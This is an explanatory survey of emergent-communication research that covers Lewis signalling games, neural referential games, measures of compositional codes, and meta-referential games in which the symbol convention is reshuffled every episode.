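# Emergent communication games as tests of learning new symbol conventions, and the speaker-listener role swap

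## What is a referential game, and what counts as learning a convention?

A referential game is a cooperative game for two players. The speaker sees an object and sends a message about it, and the listener must work out from the message which object the speaker saw. The symbols have no meaning at the start, so the players win reliably only if they come to pair symbols with objects in the same way. Such a pairing is a convention, or code, which holds only because its users follow it.

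Philosophers took up such games to explain how words could first acquire meaning. Language can hardly have begun with an explicit agreement, since the parties would have needed a language to reach it. Bertrand Russell mocked the idea as "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders". Computer scientists use the same games to study how artificial agents come to communicate, a field called emergent communication. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) surveys 181 publications in the field and traces its basic setting to the philosopher David Lewis. Early work relied on hand-crafted simulations, and research surged between 2016 and 2018 with agents that learn by trial and error.

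Referential games can also test whether an agent can learn or create a convention during play. If the code changes with each new round of play, a good score suggests that the agent can. The strength of this evidence depends on the details of the game and on what counts as learning a convention.

### Lewis's signalling game

Lewis set out the game in his book *Convention* (1969). The smallest version has two states of the world, two signals and two acts. States 1 and 2 are equally likely. The speaker (the "sender" in much of the literature) sees the state and sends signal A or signal B. The listener (the "receiver") sees only the signal and performs act 1 or act 2. Act 1 is right in state 1 and act 2 is right in state 2. Both players earn 1 for a right act and 0 for a wrong one, so their interests never conflict.

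A pure strategy is a fixed rule for what to do in each case. The speaker has four: send A in state 1 and B in state 2, do the reverse, always send A, or always send B. The listener has four as well. That makes 16 pairs, and each pair wins a definite share of its games:

| Speaker's rule | Listener: A→1, B→2 | Listener: A→2, B→1 | Listener: always 1 | Listener: always 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1→A, state 2→B | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
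| State 1→B, state 2→A | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always A | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always B | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Of the sixteen pairs of speaker and listener strategies, two always succeed, and Lewis called these signalling systems. Another two always fail because the listener gives each signal the opposite meaning from the speaker. In the remaining twelve, at least one player ignores what they see, and the pair succeeds half the time.

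Nothing in the table favours one signalling system over the other, and swapping the letters A and B throughout leaves the game unchanged. This is the sense in which a convention is arbitrary. The choice still matters to each player, because a speaker using one system and a listener using the other score 0, which is worse than no communication at all. A listener who knows that the speaker uses one of the two systems, but has no idea which, can expect to win half the games, the same as a listener who ignores the signals. Knowing more about the states or the acts won't help, because the listener needs to know which system the speaker uses.

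Game theory has a compact way to write this down. In the notation of Witzel (2010), in *Signaling games*, the payoff that a pair can expect is a sum over all states t, signals s and acts a:

U(σ, ρ) = Σ τ(t) · σ(s | t) · ρ(a | s) · u(t, s, a)

Here τ(t) is the probability of the state, σ(s | t) the probability that the speaker sends s in that state, ρ(a | s) the probability that the listener answers s with a, and u the payoff. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can raise the sum by changing strategy alone. The smallest game has six equilibria in pure strategies. Two are the signalling systems, and the other four are pooling equilibria, in which the speaker always sends the same signal and the listener always performs the same act. In a pooling equilibrium the sum is one half, and neither player can raise it alone because the signal carries no information about the state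 and the listener's act does not depend on the signal.

How often players get stuck depends on the number of states and how likely each one is. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms reports that when there are two equally likely states and successful strategies spread through a population, almost every starting point leads to a signalling system. If state 1 instead occurs 90% of the time, a listener who always performs act 1 wins 90% of games, and the population can settle there with no information passing. With three equally likely states, a population can end up in partial pooling, where the speaker uses one signal for two of the states and the pair wins two thirds of its games. About 4.7% of simulated runs ended this way. A pair can therefore score well above chance with a code that leaves out much of the information about the state. *David Lewis in the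 Lab* (Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, 2015) found that small groups of people in the laboratory quickly develop signalling conventions, but do so less reliably when there are more than two states or when some states are likelier than others.

Lewis built a general definition of convention on this kind of case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), a regularity in a population's behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, has roughly the same preferences as the others, and prefers general conformity provided nearly all the rest conform. There must also be an alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, to which everyone would have preferred general conformity if nearly all the rest had conformed to it. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows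 it, and so on.

Taken literally, that account requires a neural network to have expectations about its partner, and even expectations about expectations. It is far from clear that a network trained on a reward signal has either. The philosopher Tyler Burge offered a weaker account that suits artificial agents better, because it locates the arbitrariness in the situation rather than in the participants' beliefs. For Burge, a practice is conventional if it arose by historical accident and its users could, with comparable effort, have learned an incompatible practice that did the same job. A code that two networks happen to develop during training easily meets these conditions, although the "comparable effort" can be enormous.

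### The neural version

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, turned Lewis's game into a task for two networks. The states are photographs of 463 everyday concepts, such as cats and apples. Each game draws two concepts and one photograph of each, and makes one of the photographs the target. Both networks see both photographs, but only the speaker is told which is the target. The speaker picks one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The listener sees the symbol and the photographs, in random order, and points to one photograph. Both networks receive a reward of 1 if it is the target and 0 otherwise. They share no weights (the adjustable numbers that determine a network's behaviour) and learn only from these rewards.

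After 50,000 training iterations in batches of 32, the pairs won between 99% and 100% of test games, without always developing a rich vocabulary. One type of speaker used up to 58 different symbols, but another, with a simpler architecture, used only two and still won 99% of the time, apparently by marking objects roughly as living or non-living. Such a crude distinction is nearly always enough when the listener has only one wrong picture to rule out.

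The wrong candidates are called distractors, and later designs use more of them. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) gave the listener five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and showed the speaker only the target. The speaker could now send a string of symbols from an alphabet of 100. When strings were limited to two symbols, the agents used 31 distinct messages for 363 concepts and still won 92% of training games. When strings could have up to ten symbols, they used 355 messages, close to one per concept, and won 98.5%. The experimenter chooses the message length, vocabulary and distractors, which together determine how fine-grained a code has to be.

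Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change the final error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This calculation can't pass from the listener back to the speaker through a discrete symbol, because the speaker sends, for example, either symbol 22 or symbol 10, with no slightly different symbol in between. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) reviews several ways around this problem, including the popular REINFORCE algorithm.

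REINFORCE learns from sampled choices. The speaker network assigns a probability to every symbol and draws one at random according to those probabilities. When messages are strings, it repeats this symbol by symbol. The listener assigns a probability to every candidate and draws one in the same way. The algorithm then shifts the weights so as to make the choices just taken more probable, in proportion to the reward. In the 2018 game the quantity to maximise for a single round is

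R · ( Σ log π_S(symbol | earlier symbols, target) + log π_L(choice | message, candidates) )

where π_S and π_L are the probabilities that the speaker and the listener gave to what they did, and R is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Averaged over many games, this climbs the same expected payoff that Witzel's formula describes, with networks in the place of σ and ρ. An extra term rewards the networks for keeping their choices varied, so that they do not settle too soon on a poor code.

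The method is slow because a lost game, with R = 0, provides no information about which symbol would have been better, while a won game strengthens whatever the agents did, including lucky guesses. Brandizzi notes that this causes high variance and instability, and describes the main alternative, the Gumbel-softmax method. It replaces the discrete choice of a symbol with a smooth approximation during training, so that error information can flow from the listener back to the speaker. Several groups have reported better results with it.

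REINFORCE is still commonly used, sometimes with a more informative reward. In *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025), where a speaker names a colour, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the listener gave to the right colour, so a near miss earns a higher reward than a confident error. The basic set-up has also changed little. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) still uses a single round, one message and several distractors, with small recurrent networks that write and read the symbols one at a time.

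The speaker and listener need not learn in the same way. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, train the speaker by REINFORCE and the listener by ordinary supervised learning. When a game fails, the listener is shown which object the speaker meant and adjusts towards that answer. The speaker receives a reward of zero and does not change, so only the listener adapts after a failure. The training differs because the listener has a right answer to learn from, while any unused symbol would have been equally right for the speaker.

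### Variants of the game

Denamganaï and Walker (2020), in *ReferentialGym*, sorted versions of the game into a common scheme. In the discriminative form, the listener picks the target out of several candidates, as in both of the games above. In the generative form, there are no candidates, and the listener must reconstruct the target or list its attributes. In a descriptive game, the listener must decide whether what it sees is the same as what the speaker saw.

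Choi, Lazaridou and de Freitas (2018), in *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning from Raw Visual Input*, used the descriptive form, with objects in eight colours and five shapes. Pairing objects at random made the game too lenient, and the agents talked about colour and ignored shape. For any given object, 36 of the 40 possible partners either differ from it in colour or match it completely, so colour alone gives the right answer 90% of the time. To give the agents a reason to mention shape, the researchers had to add many pairs that colour could not distinguish, such as a red box and a red sphere. They also had to judge accuracy against a baseline of about 75%, which a listener could score by always answering "different", because a quarter of the batch consisted of deliberate matches.

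The same experiment illustrates another variation, which can be combined with any of these forms. In a stimulus-focused game, the speaker and the listener see the same image of the target. In an object-focused (or object-centric) game, they see different views of it. Choi and colleagues rendered each coloured shape in 100 positions, so the speaker's image of a red sphere would rarely match the listener's exactly. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni had tried something similar with photographs. The speaker might see a Chihuahua and the listener a Boston terrier, with "dog" as the meaning to convey. Using different views prevents the players from relying on incidental features of an image, such as its brightness, and makes success better evidence that both attach the symbol to the same thing.

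*Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) studies agents that play from separate environments and share only the signal and the reward. Such agents can learn to coordinate without interpreting the signals in the same way. A shared payoff therefore shows that the listener's responses fit the speaker's signals, but it takes a further test to show that both agents mean the same thing by them.

### Symbols as agreements

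In *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence*, Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues (2021) proposed an account of what it takes for an agent to use symbols as people do, beyond winning at a fixed game. Their account has shaped later tests. They drew on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, for whom a symbol involves a physical mark, something it means, and someone to whom it means that. A flag, for example, stands for a particular country only because people agree that it does, so studying the cloth alone would not reveal which country. An older tradition in AI, which goes back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, instead treated symbols as physical patterns that a program manipulates by rules.

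If meaning rests on agreement, then using symbols consists of entering into, proposing and revising agreements. These are behaviours, so researchers can measure them without first settling what goes on inside the agent. Santoro and colleagues list six traits of symbolic behaviour. It is receptive and constructive. It is embedded, since the meaning of one symbol depends on the others around it, and malleable, since users can change a meaning on purpose. It is meaningful, in that the user grasps the reasons behind a chain of reasoning as well as its formal steps. It is also graded, since each of these abilities comes in degrees, and a young child may have plenty of one and little of another.

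Receptivity is the ability to appreciate existing conventions and to take up new ones. For example, a person who hears a new word with a definition, or sees one example of its use, can go on to use it. Santoro and colleagues regard receptivity as necessary for symbol use but far from sufficient, because many animals and many simple models can learn such associations to some degree. Their definition covers both conventions that a system learned long ago and conventions that it meets for the first time. *Meta-Referential Games to Learn Compositional Learning Behaviours* (Denamganaï, Missaoui and Walker, 2022), which presents a benchmark built on these traits, limits receptivity to the second kind. There it means receiving new conventions "in an online fashion", or during the interaction itself. In the paper's example, a child tells an adult the names of some toys, and the next time a name comes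 up, the adult knows which toy the child means.

Constructivity is the ability to form a new convention. Because meaning is conventional, people can assign it to any mark or sound, and they do so when it is useful. They coin terms for recurring situations, or name a unit that nobody had distinguished before and build a science on it, as with the word "gene". Two teammates in an unfamiliar situation will improvise expressions to tell one event from another. According to Santoro and colleagues, learning a new label from a few examples is receptive rather than constructive, because a human fixed the meaning beforehand.

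They described three observations that would be stronger evidence of constructivity than any they could cite. A model asked to explain an answer might invent a symbol to make its reasoning clearer. Agents on the same team might invent terms that let them talk without revealing their strategy to an opponent. Or a model might construct a new mathematical concept to prove something new. In each case the invention would serve a purpose, and nobody would have asked for a new symbol.

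A speaker in a referential game meets part of this standard. It has to produce a code that another player can decode, and the code serves the goal of winning. But the game supplies meaningless symbols and rewards the speaker for giving them meanings, so the speaker doesn't have to notice that a new term would be useful. Success as the speaker shows that an agent can make a convention when the task calls for one, but not that it would think to make one on its own.

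A convention may not need a second party. Santoro and colleagues allow that an interpreter can reach an agreement "simply internally", and *Convention for One* (2026) defends the idea against the tradition that Lewis began, arguing that a single person can form arbitrary habits that coordinate their past and future selves. If so, an agent might construct a good convention that nobody else can read. A referential game would give it no credit, since the score depends on what the listener does. The games measure whether agents can make conventions that others can use, which is the narrower sense of constructivity at issue here.

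Santoro and colleagues also assessed GPT-3 and other AI systems of 2021, and found that receptivity was their predominant trait. Large language models could conjugate a made-up verb after reading its definition, and image generators could draw a radish in a tutu. Constructivity was rarer. Language models had some success at naming what unlike things have in common, for example that particle physics, tennis rackets and sewing all involve strings, but only when prompted. There was little evidence that they would devise a useful concept in pursuit of a goal. The assessment does not cover later models.

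### Learning a code and learning new codes

The networks in the games above do end up with conventions, but only after long training. Choi and colleagues' agents needed about 7,000 rounds, each on a batch of images, before their accuracy passed 90%, and by round 16,760 they shared a small set of names for each object. All of this learning went into the weights, so if the code were changed afterwards, the agents would have to start training again. This satisfies Burge's test of comparable effort, but it is nothing like an adult learning the names of a child's toys.

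Denamganaï and colleagues distinguish two kinds of learning by when they happen. An agent may acquire a code over a whole training process, or it may learn one within a single episode, from a handful of examples that it must remember and use immediately. Most work in emergent communication has studied the first kind. According to *GlossoGen* (2026), this work typically trained a pair of networks from scratch, one to send and one to receive, and researchers have only more recently had language models play Lewis games.

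Lewis's smallest game, with two states and two signals, illustrates the difference. Suppose a listener has one signalling system fixed in its weights and meets a new speaker every ten games. A coin toss decides which of the two systems each speaker uses. The listener wins all ten games if the speaker's system matches its own and none otherwise, so it averages five. A second listener knows only that each speaker uses one of the two systems, and it learns the true state after each game. It has to guess in the first game, but the feedback reveals the entire code, since if A meant state 2, B must mean state 1. It then wins the remaining nine games, so it averages nine and a half.

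The two kinds of agent are harder to tell apart when they play the speaker. A speaker with frozen weights can keep using its old code, and a listener that learns quickly will pick it up after one game and win the other nine. The pair scores as well as any pair could, even though the speaker hasn't created a new convention. A test of constructivity therefore has to make the old code useless by changing the things to be described or the symbols between episodes.

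## Can agents use a code they already share for meanings they have not seen?

A speaker and a listener may have a message for every object they trained on and still be unable to communicate about a new one. If their code has a separate, unrelated name for each kind of object, knowing the names for a red square and a blue circle does not help them with a red circle. If the code has one symbol for red and another for circle, the speaker can combine the two and the listener can work out the result. Such a code is compositional, which means that the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they are combined.

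The standard experiment tests this ability in one pair of agents with one code. Objects have attributes, such as colour and shape, each with several possible values. The pair trains on some combinations of values, such as red squares and blue circles, and then plays with held-out combinations, such as red circles. This is a zero-shot compositional test (ZSCT), where "zero-shot" means that the agents get no practice on the new combinations. Each value must appear in training, because otherwise the agents would have no occasion to develop a symbol for it. The score is the share of held-out combinations that the listener gets right.

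Many of these experiments use the generative form of the game, in which the listener must name the value of every attribute. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) relates this to the form in which the listener chooses among candidates, since choosing among all possible meanings amounts to reconstructing the target. Reconstruction is hard to get right by luck when there are many possible meanings. With two attributes of 100 values each, a random guess is right once in 10,000 games, compared with once in five when there are five candidates.

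### Measuring the code

A high score on held-out combinations does not reveal how the agents managed it, so researchers also measure the code itself. The usual measure is topographic similarity, or topsim. As *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) recounts, it came from earlier research on the evolution of language, and *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) still describes it as widely used. The idea is that in a compositional code, similar meanings get similar messages:

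topsim = the correlation, over all pairs of meanings x and y, between d(x, y) and e(m(x), m(y))

Here d is the number of attributes on which two meanings differ, m(x) is the message for meaning x, and e is the edit distance, the smallest number of symbol insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one message into the other. The correlation is Spearman's, which compares rank orders and runs from −1 to 1.

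Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, added two measures that look for particular kinds of structure. Both rely on entropy, H, which is the uncertainty about something in bits, and on mutual information, I, which is how far knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Positional disentanglement, or posdis, is high when each place in the message carries information about only one attribute:

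posdis = (1/L) · Σ_j [ I(s_j ; a₁) − I(s_j ; a₂) ] / H(s_j)

L is the length of the message and s_j the symbol in place j. The attribute about which that symbol carries the most information is a₁, and the runner-up is a₂. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement, or bosdis, ignores order and looks only at how often each symbol occurs:

bosdis = (1/V) · Σ_k [ I(n_k ; a₁) − I(n_k ; a₂) ] / H(n_k)

V is the number of symbols in the vocabulary and n_k the number of times symbol k occurs in the message. A small example with two attributes of two values shows how far the measures can disagree:

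| Meaning | Positional code | Tangled code | Free-order code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | aa | aa | ac |
| 01 | ab | bb | ad |
| 10 | ba | ab | cb |
| 11 | bb | ba | db |
| **topsim** | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| **posdis** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| **bosdis** | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

The six pairs of meanings, 00–01, 00–10, 00–11, 01–10, 01–11 and 10–11, differ on 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1 attributes respectively. In the positional code, the edit distances are the same as these differences, so the correlation is perfect. In the tangled code, the edit distances are 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2. The largest distances are for pairs whose meanings differ on only one attribute, and the correlation is −0.5.

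The tangled code is still unambiguous, so a pair that had learned all four messages would win every game. Its first letter gives the value of the second attribute. Its second letter is "a" if the two values match and "b" if they differ, so on its own that letter carries no information about either attribute. Posdis is therefore 0.5, the average of 1 for the first letter and 0 for the second.

The positional code gets a bosdis of 0 because a letter has no meaning apart from its position. "ab" and "ba" contain the same letters but stand for different meanings. In the free-order code, "a" and "b" always refer to the first attribute and "c" and "d" to the second, so bosdis is 1. But the two letters in a message swap places when the first attribute has the value 1, and this alone halves the topsim, even though anyone who knew the four letters could easily read the code.

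### Large and varied sets of meanings

Chaabouni and colleagues ran the largest early study of how these scores relate to success on new combinations. Each meaning had two to four attributes with 4 to 100 possible values each, and the speaker received it as a list of values rather than an image. Messages had a fixed length of at least three symbols, and the listener had to reconstruct every attribute. The researchers trained pairs of agents on 90% of the combinations and tested them on the other 10%, counting only pairs that got more than 99.9% of the training set right. The agents were small recurrent networks. The researchers could not get transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, to play the game successfully.

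Agents did better on new combinations of attribute values when there were more possible meanings, with a correlation of 0.86. With two attributes of 10 values each, which make 100 meanings, pairs of agents that had mastered the training set got none of the new combinations right. With two attributes of 100 values each, which make 10,000 meanings, they got nearly all of them right. Some researchers had concluded from failures with few meanings that neural networks need special designs to generalise. Chaabouni and colleagues advised trying a larger set of meanings first.

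A larger world also supplies more training examples, so a further experiment fixed the number of examples by drawing 10,000 combinations from each of three grids, with 100 by 100, 140 by 140 and 200 by 200 values. Accuracy on new combinations fell from 92.7% in the smallest grid to 66.7% and then 22.8% in the larger ones. The agents trained on most of the possible partners of each value in the smallest grid, but on fewer than a quarter in the largest. A value that appears with many partners is easier to recognise as a separate part. However, the agents also saw each value half as often in the largest grid as in the smallest, so the comparison doesn't entirely isolate the effect of partner variety.

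Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, have since separated the two factors in image recognition. They trained networks to name two attributes of a picture, such as colour and shape, and varied the number of pictures independently of the number of combinations. Training on more values of each attribute and more combinations helped the networks with new combinations, but training on more pictures of the same combinations did not. The paper also proves that a network needs to see only two combinations per value to generalise to new ones, if it represents each combination as the sum of one part for each attribute. The networks represented combinations this way only when the training data were highly diverse.

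In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots learned to carry out commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, practising on a third of the possible sentences. Success on the remaining sentences was 85.1% with a vocabulary of 17 words and 29% with 11. Neither this study nor the one above involves agents inventing a code, but both support the 2020 finding that variety in training matters a great deal.

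### Does a code have to be compositional to generalise?

The more surprising result of 2020 was that a code's structure seemed to matter little for accuracy on new combinations. Chaabouni and colleagues compared runs within each of 141 settings, and in only four did any of the three measures of structure correlate significantly with that accuracy. With three measures and a 1% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about four. In the setting they examined most closely, codes with more than 98% accuracy had a posdis from 0.02 to 0.72 and a topsim from 0.11 to 0.64. But most settings had at most ten runs, and with ten runs a correlation has to reach about 0.8 to pass the threshold, so a moderate correlation could easily have been missed.

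One of the successful codes gives an idea of how this is possible. It had three places for two attributes. When the researchers kept the symbol in the third place and shuffled the others, the listener still got the first attribute right 89% of the time. When they kept only the second place, it got the second attribute right 68% of the time. The first place was almost useless alone, but keeping it with either of the others raised accuracy on the matching attribute to 100%, because it resolved the ambiguities they left. Another code, with a posdis of 0.05, also generalised almost perfectly, though no single place was enough to recover either attribute more than 8% of the time.

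Of the codes with a posdis above 0.5, 90% scored over 80% on new combinations, compared with only 11% of those with a topsim above 0.5. Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that positional structure is sufficient for generalisation but not necessary. They also found that new listeners learned the more compositional codes faster, and suggested that this may be the main benefit of such structure.

Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) argued in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* that whether a code generalises well depends on what the listener has to do with it. They wrote two codes by hand for pairs of numbers from a set of 31. In the positional code, the message was the two numbers themselves. In the entangled code, it was their difference and sum, so 5 and 3 became 2 and 8, with results wrapping round at 31. Listeners that had to recover the original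 numbers got 97% of new pairs right with the positional code and about 8–10% with the entangled one. When listeners had to output the difference and sum instead, the results were reversed.

This shows that compositional codes do not have an advantage in every task, and that an entangled code can be a severe handicap in the usual task of referential games, which is to recover the attributes. The entangled codes of Chaabouni and colleagues were not such a handicap, probably because the speaker and listener had trained together and so settled on forms of entanglement that the listener could undo.

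Results also depend on which combinations are held out. In *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, Auersperger and Pecina (2022) argued that holding out a random 10% of a densely sampled grid makes the test too easy. They used the same game, with two attributes of 100 values, but included one value in only three training examples. They then tested the networks on the other 196 combinations containing that rare value. The original networks got 91% of ordinary new combinations right and none of those with the rare value. Networks with a modified attention mechanism (a component that selects which parts of the input to use at each step) got 98% of the ordinary combinations and 42% of the rare-value ones right.

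On this harder test, no run succeeded with both a low posdis and a low topsim, although many runs with high scores failed. Auersperger and Pecina concluded that a compositional code is necessary for generalisation but not sufficient, the reverse of the earlier finding. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because every successful run used the modified networks, which also produced more compositional codes. The design of the network clearly matters in its own right. When they trained an original listener on a perfectly regular code written by hand, it got only 44% of the rare-value combinations right, while a modified listener got all of them.

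Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, questions the measures instead. Natural languages are compositional, but they also contain variation, such as synonyms, words with several meanings, flexible word order, and forms like "went" that express two things at once. All of these can lower the scores, as the free-order code above illustrates. In experiments first published with Kenny Smith in 2023, pairs of networks described 15,625 simple sentences made of a subject, a verb and an object. They got about 97% of ordinary new sentences right and between 73% and 82% on a harder selection. Their codes' average topsim was only 0.14 to 0.21, but a perfectly regular code scored just 0.62 and a random one 0.

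Early in training, more regular codes generalised much better. The link faded as the codes improved, which suggests that a code has to be regular enough for the task but gains little from further regularity. This would explain why Chaabouni and colleagues, who compared only pairs that had finished training, found almost no correlation. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) accepts this account and concludes that people and neural agents probably never differed in this respect. The review also describes an experiment in which people, small recurrent networks and GPT-3 all learned artificial languages better when the languages were more structured.

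Conklin treats success on new combinations as the evidence that a code is compositional. This makes compositional codes necessary for generalisation by definition, so no experiment could show otherwise. The data do support the narrower claim that a low topsim is poor evidence against structure. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) also supports this claim. Its method searches a code for recurring pieces of form that go with particular pieces of meaning. In several emergent codes, most pieces stood for close to one element of meaning each, a sign of compositional structure, and this had no obvious relation to topsim. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) notes that the field has largely treated single characters as the units of meaning, which would hide any structure made of longer pieces.

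### Sets, concepts and spurious features

With images, agents can pass the test without using the attributes. In a stimulus-focused game, the message can refer to an incidental, or "spurious", feature of the shared picture, such as the shade in one corner. This works as well for a red triangle the agents have never seen as for a familiar one.

Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, changed the game to rule this out. They too trained small networks from scratch. In their set game, the speaker has to convey what ten different targets have in common, for example that all are red triangles, and the listener has to separate them from ten distractors. In their concept game the two agents also see different examples. A description of one picture's pixels is no use for ten pictures, and still less for ten that the speaker hasn't seen. The listener judges each picture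 separately, so guessing gives 50%. For coloured shapes the results were:

| Game | Accuracy, familiar concepts | Accuracy, new concepts | Match between messages and concepts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 97% | 98% | 0.04 |
| Set | 92% | 87% | 0.59 |
| Concept | 88% | 75% | 0.66 |

The last column gives the mutual information between messages and concepts, adjusted for chance. The single-object agents did best on new combinations, but their messages were almost unrelated to the concepts. They used many different messages for red triangles, while the concept-game agents nearly always sent the same one. The accuracies are not strictly comparable, because the set and concept games included harder concepts such as "blue or rectangle". But the codes still differed when all the agents played the single-object game. The adjusted mutual information was then 0.04 for agents trained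 on that game, 0.43 for those trained on sets and 0.60 for those trained on concepts.

Moving agents between games exposed the spurious features most clearly. Agents trained on single objects scored 56% in the set game and 50% in the concept game, even though the concepts were the same combinations of colour and shape. Agents trained on sets scored 91% with single objects and 90% in the concept game. The pattern was similar but weaker with photographs of birds. A ZSCT with images is therefore good evidence of recombination only if the game stops agents from relying on the details of one picture. Chaabouni and colleagues' attribute lists avoid this problem because they contain no such details.

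Even the better codes were only partly compositional. Mu and Goodman trained a model to merge the messages for two simple concepts, such as "yellow" and "triangle", into one message for both, then tested it on pairs it had not seen. Listeners from the concept game were 70% accurate with the merged messages, compared with 84% with the speaker's own messages and 56% with the speaker's message for the most similar concept. The speaker's message for a green triangle contained symbols from its message for "green" but none from its message for "triangle".

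*CtD* (2026) obtains more compositional codes by having agents learn basic concepts first. The agents start with games that have several targets at once, where they build a codebook of these concepts. They then play an ordinary referential game and describe new images by combining codebook entries. On some datasets they reached perfect accuracy and perfect compositionality scores. Agents can evidently develop a fully compositional code when training encourages it, even though they can succeed at the ordinary game without one.

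### The code itself never changes

In all of these experiments, the agents recombine parts that they learned in training, which Denamganaï and colleagues call compositional behaviour. They distinguish this from compositional learning behaviour, in which an agent meets new parts in a few combinations and must recombine them within the same episode. The ZSCT described here measures only compositional behaviour.

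Suppose a listener has learned the positional code from the table perfectly, and the speaker then swaps the letters "a" and "b" throughout. The messages for 00, 01, 10 and 11 become bb, ba, ab and aa. The new code is exactly as compositional as the old one, and all three measures keep their values because they depend on the pattern of the messages, not on which letter means what. As in Lewis's smallest game, a listener with fixed habits now fails every time, while one that can learn needs a single example, provided it knows that each place still names the same attribute. Both listeners would score 100% on held-out combinations in the old code, so the standard experiment cannot distinguish them.

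## How is a game built so that the convention is new every time?

A game has to change the code in every episode, and show the new code in use before testing the listener on it, to distinguish a listener that can learn new codes from one with fixed habits. Cope and Schoots built a small game that does this (*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, 2021).

An episode starts with a teaching phase. Both players see the same three observations one after another, and the speaker sends a symbol for each from a vocabulary of five. Then only the speaker sees one of the three again and sends a symbol, and the listener has to identify which observation it was. Agents that trained on this game by playing both roles did not need the teaching phase, because each learned one code, stored it in its weights and used it in every episode.

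Cope and Schoots's remedy was vocabulary permutation. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random relabelling of the symbols and applies it to everything the speaker sends. A speaker may always use 1, 2 and 3 for the three observations, but the listener receives 4, 1 and 5 in one episode and 2, 5 and 3 in the next. There are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways to label three observations with five symbols, and all are equally likely. The listener therefore can't interpret the final symbol on its own and has to remember which observation it went with in the teaching phase.

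The agents can do this because their networks have a memory that starts empty in each episode and changes at every step, while the weights stay the same. Cope and Schoots use this memory to define what it means to establish a code within an episode. Suppose the listener saw observation o_t together with a certain symbol at step t, and receives the same symbol again at step t+k. If z is the content of its memory, the code counts as established when

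I(z_{t+k+1} ; o_t) − I(z_{t+k} ; o_t) > 0

and this increase depends causally on both the earlier message and the later one. In words, hearing the symbol again makes the memory carry more information about the observation that went with it. The causal condition excludes fixed codes, where the later message would have the same effect without the earlier one.

### The meta-referential game

Cope and Schoots's observations have no parts to recombine, so their game cannot test compositional learning behaviour. The Symbolic Behaviour Benchmark adds attributes. Its unit is the meta-referential game, an episode made up of many short referential games. One of its designers restates the procedure in a later paper, Denamganaï (2026), in *On Compositional Learning Behaviours in Formal Mathematics*. An episode runs as follows:

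1. The program draws the number of values for each attribute at random, for example between two and five, and generates every combination of values.
2. It sets some of the combinations aside for testing.
3. It draws a random permutation of the vocabulary.
4. In the supporting phase, the agents play games about the other combinations until every value has appeared at least a set number of times. After each game, the listener sees exactly what the speaker saw, whether or not its answer was right.
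5. In the querying phase, the agents play games about the combinations set aside. The feedback continues, so the listener can go on learning.

The games take the descriptive form, so the listener only has to say whether it sees the same combination as the speaker. Accuracy in the querying phase is the score on the zero-shot compositional test. The "meta" in the name refers to meta-learning, or learning to learn. The training algorithm changes the weights only between episodes, using the rewards from whole episodes. Because the code changes every episode, the weights can improve the score only by storing a way of learning codes.

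A right answer earns +1 in either phase. A wrong answer earns 0 in the supporting phase, which is practice, and −2 in the querying phase, which is the test. A listener that guesses at random is right half the time, so it averages +0.5 per supporting game and −0.5 per querying game. It has to be right more than two thirds of the time to average above zero in the querying phase. The penalty gives querying games three times the weight of supporting games in training, but it doesn't change which answer is best, since the listener can't abstain.

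Denamganaï prints part of an episode with three attributes (instruments, sports and vegetables) and 16 symbols. A rule-based speaker uses a positional code, with one place in the message for each attribute. These are the first five games:

| Game | What the speaker saw | What the listener received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | piano, swimming, eggplant | 8, 5, 6 |
| 2 | piano, golf, pepper | 8, 11, 13 |
| 3 | oboe, rugby, broccoli | 3, 9, 2 |
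| 4 | oboe, skiing, eggplant | 3, 15, 6 |
| 5 | drums, golf, pepper | 12, 11, 13 |

After seeing five combinations in these games, the listener knows the symbols for three instruments, four sports and three vegetables, which is enough to decode 36 combinations. If the next message is 12, 9, 6, the listener can work out that the speaker saw drums, rugby and eggplant, even though those three have never appeared together.

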